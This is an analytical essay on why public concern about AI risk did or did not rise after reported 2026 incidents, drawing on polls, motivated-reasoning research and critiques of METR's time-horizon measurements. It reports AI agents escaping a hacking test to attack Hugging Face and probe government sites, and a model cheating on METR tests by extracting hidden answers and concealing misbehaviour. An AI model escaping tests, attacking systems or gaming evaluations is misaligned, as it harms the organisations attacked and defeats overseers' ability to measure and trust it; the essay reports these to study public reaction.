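Ordinary people judged how risky something was mainly by how much they dreaded it. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and how unknown its risks seemed, and many people considered it extremely dangerous even though experts rated its risk much lower.

Hidden AI behaviour closely fits the description of an unknown risk, and human extinction is about as dreadful as an outcome can be. By Slovic's account, people should therefore find the danger alarming when they think about it, but research on availability suggests they may rarely do so. These findings fit together fairly well if availability affects whether a risk comes to mind and dread affects how people feel once it does. That would help explain why nearly three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned about human survival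 when a pollster asks, but very few name AI as a top issue.

People also vary widely in how likely they think a danger is when they can't observe it, and with no examples to go by, they can defend almost any number. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

Slovic also explains why a minor accident sometimes causes a major reaction. A train crash can kill dozens of people without changing anyone's opinion of trains, because people think they understand how trains fail. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, yet it greatly increased opposition to nuclear power, because people took it as a sign that worse could follow. In July 2026, an AI system escaped a test and attacked a company, which should have the same effect even if the attack did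 little damage.

### From the July intrusion to Amodei's essay

The main events came within eleven weeks:

- **11–13 July.** During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- **30 July.** Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported.
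- **26 August.** OpenAI and METR published their investigations. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- **8 September.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".
- **9 September.** Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. SmarterArticles adds that he said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend.
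- **12 September.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower gains in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, as did Elon Musk.
- **By 25 September.** OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

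Claims about hidden AI processes usually rest on evidence from the company responsible, but the first evidence of the July intrusion came from the victim. Hugging Face reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. Sceptics who distrust everything AI companies publish about their models still have to explain why Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

One intrusion was also enough to show that AI agents can attack a real company without their developer's knowledge.

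One intrusion can't show how often intrusions happen or whether they are becoming more common. A monthly count of disclosures could also mislead, because Anthropic's breaches began in April but the public learned of them at the end of July. The July jump in disclosures may partly reflect companies looking harder for incidents.

### Did concern rise?

*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. YouGov also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the staff warnings.

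We can tell whether the incidents raised concern only if the same pollster asked the same question before and after them. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare, since most surveys capture a single moment. Pollsters also tend to write new questions once a subject is in the news. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, but without a June result for the same question, the poll can't show whether opinion changed over the summer.

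Some questions do have an earlier reading.

| Source | What the share measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
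| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's comparison covers the whole summer and shows no increase. The share who expected more good than harm was also unchanged, at 34%. If the incidents had caused a reaction like the one to Three Mile Island, some of it should appear here. Perhaps it doesn't because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, which an attack on a software company hardly affects. A person could have become much more worried about humanity and still given the same answer as in March.

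The Reuters/Ipsos question is about society, which makes it more relevant. Reuters' story, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), calls the September result a record, but the series only began in March, and the rise from August was three points. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The August poll was also taken after the Hugging Face attack became public, so the rise since then can't measure the first reaction to it.

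The largest change in the table occurred over three years and only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that worry rose 19 points among liberals and fell one point among conservatives. Both groups had access to the same news, so the incidents alone can't explain the difference. Other polls in September found smaller political gaps. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as Landymore reports.

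### Concern before the summer

Much of the increase came before any of these incidents. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year.

Concern can also fall. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Around the start of December 2024, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. People became less worried during roughly the period in which time horizons grew tenfold, which is hard to explain if their worry was following the trend. It makes more sense if they were responding to news coverage, which was intense in the months after ChatGPT's release and then shifted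 to other subjects.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest changes in opinion that never happened. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov, in a survey for Yahoo News, that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Later polls by The Argument, Politico and ABC produced figures of 27%, 63% and 33%. Read as a trend, these results would suggest that fear halved, more than doubled and then halved again within a year, but the pollsters had simply asked different questions.

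SmarterArticles makes this mistake when it says that the September warnings moved the numbers and that belief "rose on cue". Its evidence is a single reading from Politico's poll. The same kind of comparison could show that the summer calmed people. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In late September, 64% said so in the Associated Press–NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

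### Incidents, warnings and coverage

Even a clear jump in September wouldn't show what caused it. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, when respondents had already had eight weeks to read about the Hugging Face attack. The warnings and the incidents probably also strengthened each other's effect. Hubinger's estimate might have received little attention if no AI agent had attacked anyone that year, and the intrusion might have interested only security specialists if Anthropic's own staff hadn't said that AI could kill everyone.

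Politicians added to the coverage. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and later that month President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. A Republican who heard about the attack from Trump's supporters and a Democrat who heard about it from Sanders may have learned quite different things.

The best evidence on the incidents alone would come from polls that asked the same question in June, in August and after 12 September. The change from June to August would mostly reflect the intrusions, and the later change would mostly reflect the warnings. Reuters/Ipsos has asked its question since March, so its monthly results come closest. But it asks only whether AI's impact on society is good or bad, which is a poor measure of whether people believe AI agents can escape a test.

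### What people concluded

The polls didn't ask whether people inferred a trend from the attacks, but they did ask which dangers people take seriously.

ABC's October poll asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth.

| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
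| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking, the top-ranked danger, had just been in the news. Availability would predict this ranking, which suggests that many people expect more incidents of the same kind without expecting AI to become capable of something far worse. But hacking would deserve the top place in any case, since it had already happened and extinction had not. Only an earlier measurement could show whether the gap between hacking and extinction grew over the summer.

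Quinnipiac's September poll and the CBS News poll both found that people were still more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone, even after two months of news about autonomous agents. Most people can easily remember a criminal or a terrorist, and one summer of incidents may not have made rogue AI agents feel as familiar.

Some evidence suggests that people blamed the whole industry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But all these questions were about AI companies as a group,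 so someone who blamed only OpenAI couldn't say so. Pollsters could test this by asking about each company separately. If trust in Google and Meta had fallen as much as trust in OpenAI and Anthropic, people would probably have seen the intrusions as a problem with AI in general.

People can also want slower development without believing in a trend. For example, someone could reasonably conclude from the attack on Hugging Face that AI companies are careless with whatever they build.

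### Whether the change will last

Reactions to rare disasters tend to fade. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose sharply in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to normal. Communities in the same television market that hadn't flooded also bought more insurance, but the increase was about a third as large. Nearly everyone learned of the AI incidents of 2026 through the news, as those communities learned of the floods, so the reaction may be fairly weak and fade as coverage does.

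AI may differ from floods because the incidents could keep coming. A person who hears about a new one every month has no time to forget, but she may start to see them as normal. She could then be less alarmed by the tenth intrusion than by the first, even if the tenth did more harm.

The polls since September don't show which is happening. ABC's October poll and the Russian poll from November found plenty of concern, but neither report gives an earlier result for comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, so a third survey in 2027 would show whether opinion had moved since the attack, though not how high concern had climbed in September.

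There is also no good evidence about what people did. SmarterArticles argues that belief rose but "nothing happened". It cites a march in London that drew about 300 people, and a Gallup list of Americans' worries that didn't include AI. The march took place in February 2026 and Gallup's survey in March, months before the incidents, so neither can show how people responded. Gallup also asked people to rate 16 worries it had chosen, so they had no chance to name AI.

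## Rejecting unwelcome conclusions

Some people may reject warnings about AI, such as that it will take their jobs or kill everyone, because they don't want the warnings to be true. In experiments, Americans agreed somewhat less with unpleasant forecasts about AI than with neutral or pleasant ones. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could an honest belief that the unpleasant forecasts were less likely.

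### How a wish affects reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the classic account, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still defines the term in nearly the same words.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for reasons that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find some. The search seems fair to them, but what they want to believe influences which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind.

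Kunda describes a study in which Thomas Gilovich drew sports fans' attention to a fluke that might have decided a game. This restored the faith of the losing team's fans and made them think their team more likely to win a rematch. When there was no fluke, they lost faith. They seem to have needed an excuse to keep believing in the team, although Kunda cautions that fans of the two teams may have started with different beliefs.

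A local counterexample can provide the same kind of excuse. Someone who hates the idea of AI overtaking people could be accused of wishful thinking if she dismissed a growth curve because it frightened her. But if a chatbot has just put her trains in the wrong order, she can cite that real mistake as a respectable reason to doubt the curve.

What people want to be true can also affect how they use statistics. Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso asked people how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the season's final rankings. Only people who expected watching to be hard work judged that several competitions were a better guide than one. That belief suited them, because if each extra competition adds a lot of information, they would need to watch only a few. They may also just have thought harder about the problem. Similarly, someone could discount a colleague's praise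 for a chatbot because it rests on one case, but draw a general conclusion from a single failure.

Motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous, according to the University of Kansas. Meikle's example there is a man with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer who points to his good health so far and puts his risk at 20%. AI forecasts leave at least as much room for this. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that someone who hoped for slow progress could adopt the low end without contradicting METR.

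Clear evidence limits how far people can believe what they want to. In another study that Kunda describes, people saw a man get a perfect score on history questions. Those who expected to play against him rated him lower than those who expected to be his partner, but still thought he was better than average. They were also more likely than the expected partners to attribute his score to luck, and they thought the average student would be better at the game than the expected partners did. People who dislike an AI system's test results can similarly say that the test was easy, which is sometimes true.

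### Doubting where one's own answers lead

Meikle tested motivated reasoning about AI in the last three studies of his 2018 dissertation. The participants, all Americans on Mechanical Turk, rated their agreement with forecasts on a scale from 1 to 7.

The fourth study asked 802 people to supply the assumptions themselves. Half compared computers with humans and the other half compared computers with chimpanzees. Each participant went through three steps:

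1. She chose how far apart the two were in intelligence, from six options. These put either side 100, 1,000 or a million times ahead.
2. She chose how fast computers were becoming more intelligent, from 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% a year.
3. She saw where her two answers would lead in 50 years, and rated how much she agreed.

If humans start $k$ times ahead and computers improve at a rate $g$ a year, then after 50 years computers are ahead by a factor of

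$$\frac{(1+g)^{50}}{k}$$

Someone who had estimated that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and chosen 50% growth would read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

Agreement averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. The difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, but chance alone would produce one that large about 2% of the time. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50%, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle had predicted a larger gap in this group because he expected exponential growth bias to be stronger there.

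A simpler reason to look at these people separately is that participants who chose low growth rates may have had no unwelcome conclusion to reject. At 1% a year, computers would be only 1.6 times as intelligent after 50 years, so a participant who put humans 100 times ahead would read that humans still led comfortably. At 50% a year, computers would overtake humans from any starting point on the list. The gap was therefore larger where the conclusion was reliably unwelcome, as motivated reasoning would predict. But people chose their growth rates after Meikle had divided them into two groups, so the 318 may have differed in other ways.

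Even in the human version, people leaned slightly towards agreeing. On average they resisted the implication a little but didn't refuse it.

Some of that resistance may have been sensible. Participants said how fast computers were improving, but nobody asked them whether that rate would last for 50 years, which the calculation assumed. Someone whose two rough guesses produce a factor of 600,000 may also reasonably doubt one of them. If she has firmer views about how computers will compare with people than about how they will compare with chimpanzees, she will have more reason to doubt her guesses in the human version, regardless of what she hopes.

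### Pleasant and unpleasant versions of the future

The fifth study gave 639 people four forecasts in neutral, pleasant or unpleasant versions. The neutral version of one forecast was that by 2040 every car on the road would drive itself. The pleasant version added that people could sleep or watch films on the way, and the unpleasant one added that humans would no longer be allowed to drive. Before rating a forecast, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true.

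In the sixth study, 909 people read that computers would soon either help with or replace humans in 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs, and that the number of such jobs would then grow by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. They wrote about either the good side of such a world, with prosperity and time for hobbies, or the bad side, with unemployment and poverty. Finally, they rated a forecast that computers would eventually do this in essentially all jobs.

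| What people rated | Unpleasant version | Neutral version | Pleasant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers carried forward 50 years | 4.29 (humans) | 4.54 (chimpanzees) | Not tested |
| Four forecasts for 2040 to 2080 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.15 |
| Computers in essentially all jobs | 3.48 | Not tested | 4.09 |

In the fifth study, unpleasant endings lowered agreement by half a point, but pleasant endings didn't raise it above the neutral versions, as they should have if people simply believed what they wanted. On logic alone, though, the pleasant endings should have lowered agreement somewhat, because adding a claim to a forecast can't make it more likely. Wishful thinking may have offset this effect, or people may have paid little attention to the endings they liked.

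The versions also differed in how much they claimed. Computers could help with every job without replacing anyone, so a person with no preference should find "help" easier to believe than "replace". Someone could also expect computers to be far more capable than humans by 2080 and still doubt one of the unpleasant forecasts, that computers would govern us. These differences could account for some of the half-point gaps, but we can't tell from the studies how much.

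Meikle also expected people to resist faster growth, and in the sixth study agreement did fall from 3.99 at the slowest rate to 3.63 at the fastest. But the forecasts had different deadlines. People in the slowest condition rated what would happen by the year 4516, while those in the fastest rated what would happen by 2055. Anyone would find it easier to believe that something will happen within 2,500 years than within 40. (At 50% growth the figure would actually have passed 125 million in 2038, so 2055 was a cautious date.)

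He had predicted that people would resist the idea of fast growth even more when its consequences were bad. The data didn't clearly show this. People may dislike a forecast and also misjudge the growth rate it describes, without either making the other worse.

Like the fourth study, Meikle and Bonner's 2024 paper found that people tended to reject the unwelcome implications of growth rates they had predicted themselves. Meikle told the University of Kansas that people don't want AI to surpass human intelligence and "therefore, we think it's not going to happen."

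That statement is stronger than the dissertation supports. The gaps it found between versions range from a quarter of a point to about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In its second study, the public gave an earlier date than AI experts for a machine that could do most human professions. If people refused to believe in such a machine because they didn't want it, they should have given a later date.

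### Protecting what makes humans special

Meikle compared humans with chimpanzees because he thought people would mind being overtaken themselves. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in 2023. They found that people who had read about advances in AI rated qualities that people think AI lacks, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human than did people who had not.

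This is good evidence that news of AI's progress affects how people think about themselves, but not that they deny the progress. A person can accept that AI writes excellent software and decide that writing software was never what made humans special. She could then believe the whole METR chart without feeling threatened, because she thinks AI lacks the qualities that matter. But AI agents don't need a quality like personality to do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

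People also don't always mind when a machine outperforms them. Meikle says it doesn't bother him that a calculator is better at arithmetic than he is, but it would if the calculator were collecting his paycheck. Many people may care more about the threat to their income than the threat to human superiority.

May argues in *why smart people make weak arguments* that AI threatens the livelihoods and status of writers, artists and other intellectuals, and that their anxiety and anger lead them to pick up whatever criticism is available, however weak. Other people supply the criticism, so they don't have to look for a reason themselves. For example, they could point to a widely shared screenshot of a chatbot's mistake.

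His account is plausible, but it is only an interpretation of what critics write. Illustrators may criticise AI pictures more than accountants do because they want AI to fail, or because they know more about pictures and so notice more mistakes.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this solution aversion in 2014. In one of their experiments, people read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, along with a proposed policy response. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the forecast when the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and 55% agreed when the policy relied on the free market.

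The effect isn't limited to Republicans. In another of the experiments, people with liberal views on gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A remedy has no bearing on whether a problem exists, so this finding is some of the most persuasive evidence that what people want can affect what they believe. But readers may also have inferred something about the author from the policy. A Republican who sees a carbon tax may assume that a political opponent chose the facts, and then trust those facts less.

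Proposed remedies for AI risk range from safety standards to a ban on superintelligence. Someone who opposes regulation, or whose business depends on better models, has a reason to hope none of them is necessary. But most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll supported the milder remedies, such as independent safety standards. Solution aversion is therefore unlikely to explain much public doubt, though it could matter among investors or politicians who oppose regulation.

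Researchers could easily run an AI version of the experiment by showing everyone the same time horizons from the same named author, then proposing a ban on superintelligence to half of them and voluntary testing to the rest. If the people shown the ban put more trust in lower estimates of AI's progress than the others did, the proposed remedy would be affecting their view of the facts.

### Loyalty to a group

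Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people's opinions on politically divisive facts help them keep their standing with the people they care about. One person's opinion about AI has almost no effect on what AI companies do. But if all her friends think the danger is a hoax, or all of them think it is obvious, she could lose their respect by disagreeing. It may be in her interest to believe what they believe, even if they are wrong.

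Pennycook (2022) explains that, in Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, the ability to reason well makes partisan differences larger. Someone good with numbers can find more faults in a study that her side dislikes.

Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results to interpret. Some saw results from a trial of a skin cream, and others saw results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun question, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was larger than among people who were bad with numbers. However, a preregistered 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues didn't confirm that numerical skill widens the gap.

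Americans are divided by party on AI, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In September, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. In Politico's poll, Harris voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

The differences between the questions could matter, because "the risks of AI" can include lost jobs and fake videos as well as extinction, and "very serious" is much stronger than "moderate". A Republican who is mildly worried about extinction would count as concerned in Politico's poll but not in YouGov's. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how far the parties disagree about existential risk. Most Trump voters also haven't dismissed that risk, even if Republican loyalty requires it.

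The gap between liberals and conservatives is also recent. In 2023, conservatives were about as likely as liberals to tell YouGov that they worried about AI ending humanity, and since then only liberals have become more worried. A long-standing difference in how the two sides feel about this danger therefore can't explain the gap.

Group loyalty could have made liberals more worried about AI. May says that hostility to large technology companies grew in 2024 and 2025 as many of their chief executives aligned themselves with President Trump, which would give liberals a political reason to think badly of AI. But liberals who expect the Trump administration not to regulate AI also have a reason unrelated to loyalty to consider it more dangerous. Polls that record only party and level of worry can't distinguish between these two explanations.

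### Avoiding thoughts of death

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public partly because they remind people that they will die. It relies on terror management theory, according to which people who are reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. The theory predicts that people will minimise or reject a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The paper even suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

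The evidence for the theory is too weak to support that conclusion. Many Labs 4, a replication project, repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with more than 1,500 participants. Some wrote about their own death and others about watching television, then all of them judged an essay praising the United States and another criticising it. The theory predicts that thinking about death makes Americans favour the patriotic essay more. The project found no such effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Some supporters of the theory dispute how the project selected its data.

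Many Labs 4 tested whether writing about death affects patriotism, so it can't rule out that people avoid warnings about AI to avoid thinking about death. Many people clearly dislike thinking about it. But without good evidence for terror management theory, we need direct evidence that fear of death makes people reject these warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when many news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. That story was also about death, and it was far more vivid than a forecast. If reminders of death made people turn away, this story should have put them off too.

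The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war, raises the same difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that mobilised the public. They say it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Those memories and pictures may explain why people could imagine the danger, but they should also have made the thought of death harder to bear.

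A more likely explanation for the few searches is that extinction seems remote and other things are more pressing. Most Americans do admit to pollsters that they worry about human survival. Extinction was the weakest theme in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but that test doesn't establish why, either.

### The same pattern without a motive

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that different prior beliefs can also produce the results it attributes to motivation. Critics were already making this objection in the 1970s, and Kunda accepts that it applies to many well-known studies. For example, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may not have wanted to believe it, or they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe.

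Suppose two readers see a report on whether an AI system is dangerous. Neither cares which answer is true, but one starts out 80% sure that the system is dangerous and the other only 20%. Both think there is an even chance that the test behind the report was good. A good test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a bad one is no better than a coin toss. If the report finds danger, a reader who started with probability $p$ should conclude that the test was good with probability

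$$\frac{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p) + 0.5}$$

| Reader's starting belief | Chance the test was good, if it finds danger | Chance the test was good, if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sure of danger | 60% | 34% |
| 20% sure of danger | 34% | 60% |

Each reader rates the test more highly when its result matches what she already believed. Both followed Bayes' theorem exactly, because a surprising result is some evidence that a test went wrong. Someone who saw only their ratings might still accuse them both of bias.

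Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experiments can't isolate the effect of political motivation. In one, researchers describe the same methods but change whether the result suits the reader's politics. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. Both experiments assign people to groups at random, which normally allows researchers to identify a cause. But changing the result also changes how plausible it seems, and changing the source also changes how trustworthy it seems, so differences in people's answers may come from plausibility or trust rather than political motivation.

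Meikle's studies have a similar weakness. He randomly assigned people to pleasant or unpleasant forecasts, but the forecasts differed in plausibility as well as appeal.

Even if the objection is right, motives could still have shaped the two readers' starting beliefs. A person could have arrived at 20% by ignoring bad news for years, in which case she would be reasoning correctly from a belief she had formed badly.

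### Separating wishes from beliefs

Kunda tried to address the problem with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine, and so had something to lose if the article was right, were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article called the risk serious.

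This design would be difficult to copy for AI. Researchers could show translators and accountants the same evidence that AI will soon replace translators. But translators know more about translation, so they might doubt the evidence for good reasons.

A better experiment would randomly assign what people wish for. Kunda describes one by Marks in 1951, in which children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. The children knew how many pictures the pack contained, but more of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them a point.

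To test whether hopes affect forecasts about AI, researchers could show everyone the same time horizons and randomly split them into two groups. People in one group would receive $20 if the next model's horizon exceeded eight hours, and people in the other would receive $20 if it didn't. Everyone would then estimate the chance of it exceeding eight hours, with a separate reward for accuracy. Because both groups would have the same evidence, any difference between their average estimates, beyond what chance would produce, would have to come from which outcome they had reason to hope for. But winning $20 matters far less than surviving, so even if the groups gave the same estimates, fear of extinction might still affect people.

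Another design removes the effect of prior beliefs by basing the test on each person's own guess. A participant estimates the length of the longest task AI can do, choosing a figure that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then receives a message that the true figure is higher or lower than her estimate. The message is equally likely to come from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong.

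By her own estimate, "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true. If she has no motive to prefer one answer, she should give either message a 50% chance of coming from the reliable source, whether she guessed one hour or 100. If people consistently trusted "lower" more, they would be favouring slow progress more than their stated beliefs justify. Researchers would still need to ask some neutral questions, such as the length of a river, in case people generally guess too high and partly realise it.

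### Motives for accepting the risk

People can also want AI risk claims to be true. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI would be embarrassed if progress stopped, and an investor who has bet on AI wants its growth to continue. Someone who hates technology companies may welcome evidence that their products are dangerous. The intellectuals in May's essay could accept or reject the claims, since a person who wants to condemn AI can call it either useless or dangerous.

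Meikle suggests that AI experts may be too optimistic about when machines will pass the Turing test, because many of them are working on the problem. If so, their optimism wasn't strong enough to make their predicted dates earlier than the public's.

Explanations of other people's disbelief can be convenient too. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to face messages about death and still act. Members of that community may find this more pleasant to believe than that the public has heard their argument and found it weak.

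Wanting to be accurate is only a partial remedy. Kunda reports experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. She also warns that careful thought may increase bias in people who already want a particular answer, because it gives them more time to find good arguments for it. By 1990, nobody had seriously tested which effect was stronger.

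## Good reasons to doubt a trend

Someone who rejects an AI forecast because she dislikes it may still be right to reject it. METR's estimates for the most capable models are imprecise, growth that looks exponential can stop, and AI can improve greatly on tests without changing people's work much. AI experts who know all this still disagree about the danger. But a good reason to doubt one step of the argument may not be a reason to doubt the others.

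### Too few long tasks

The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said people read too much into METR's chart in "a bunch of ways".

To find a model's limits, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and in 2026 it ran short of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so METR called horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks it added in November are much longer, so the warning applies to the older figures. Some shorter tasks were scarce too. In 2025 the best models' horizons grew from about one hour to about four, a range that included only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

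With so few tasks, reasonable changes to the analysis can alter the result a lot. In March, METR (2026) tried several such changes for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that anyone can read online | 7 hours 11 minutes |
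| Leave out those tasks and correct the lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Surprisingly, extra successes on short tasks would lower the estimate, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve fall slowly, which also keeps it high for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

Correcting the task lengths lowers the estimate because METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than measured. About a fifth of individual timings are off by more than a factor of three, and the longest measurements in a noisy set tend to be overestimates.

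A doubter therefore has good reason to think the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, but less reason to reject the growth in time horizons. If Opus 4.6's time horizon was really 5 hours 20 minutes and GPT-4's was still 4 minutes, the doubling time between them was 5.5 months instead of 4.7. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026) in January, stands by the long-run trend but is less sure how much growth sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times.

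### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

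METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so anyone who refuses to build an argument on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon agrees with METR. But the model cheated by breaking its testers' rules, and METR noted that it also concealed misbehaviour. The test therefore weakens a trend-based claim about the model's capabilities but strengthens a hidden-process claim about its behaviour.

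### Why exponential growth can stop

If growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, its rate at any moment is

$$r\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

where $y$ is the current level, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the growth rate at the start. When $y$ is a tenth of $K$, growth has slowed by only 10%, yet the curve has room for little more than three further doublings. METR's measurements are much too noisy to detect a 10% slowdown. A trend can therefore look perfectly exponential shortly before it flattens.

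*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicts that AI progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies will have less room to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. If this training takes up 1% of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it takes up half, the company can at most double it without a bigger budget.

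According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR looked for obstacles to further progress at Anthropic and saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR also said that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Forecasts for later years are even less certain. The METR researcher points out that one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about whether successive doublings get easier or harder, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

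Computer chips provide examples of both a successful extrapolation and a failed one. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives 77 billion by 2021, and Apple's M1 Max, released that year, had 57 billion.

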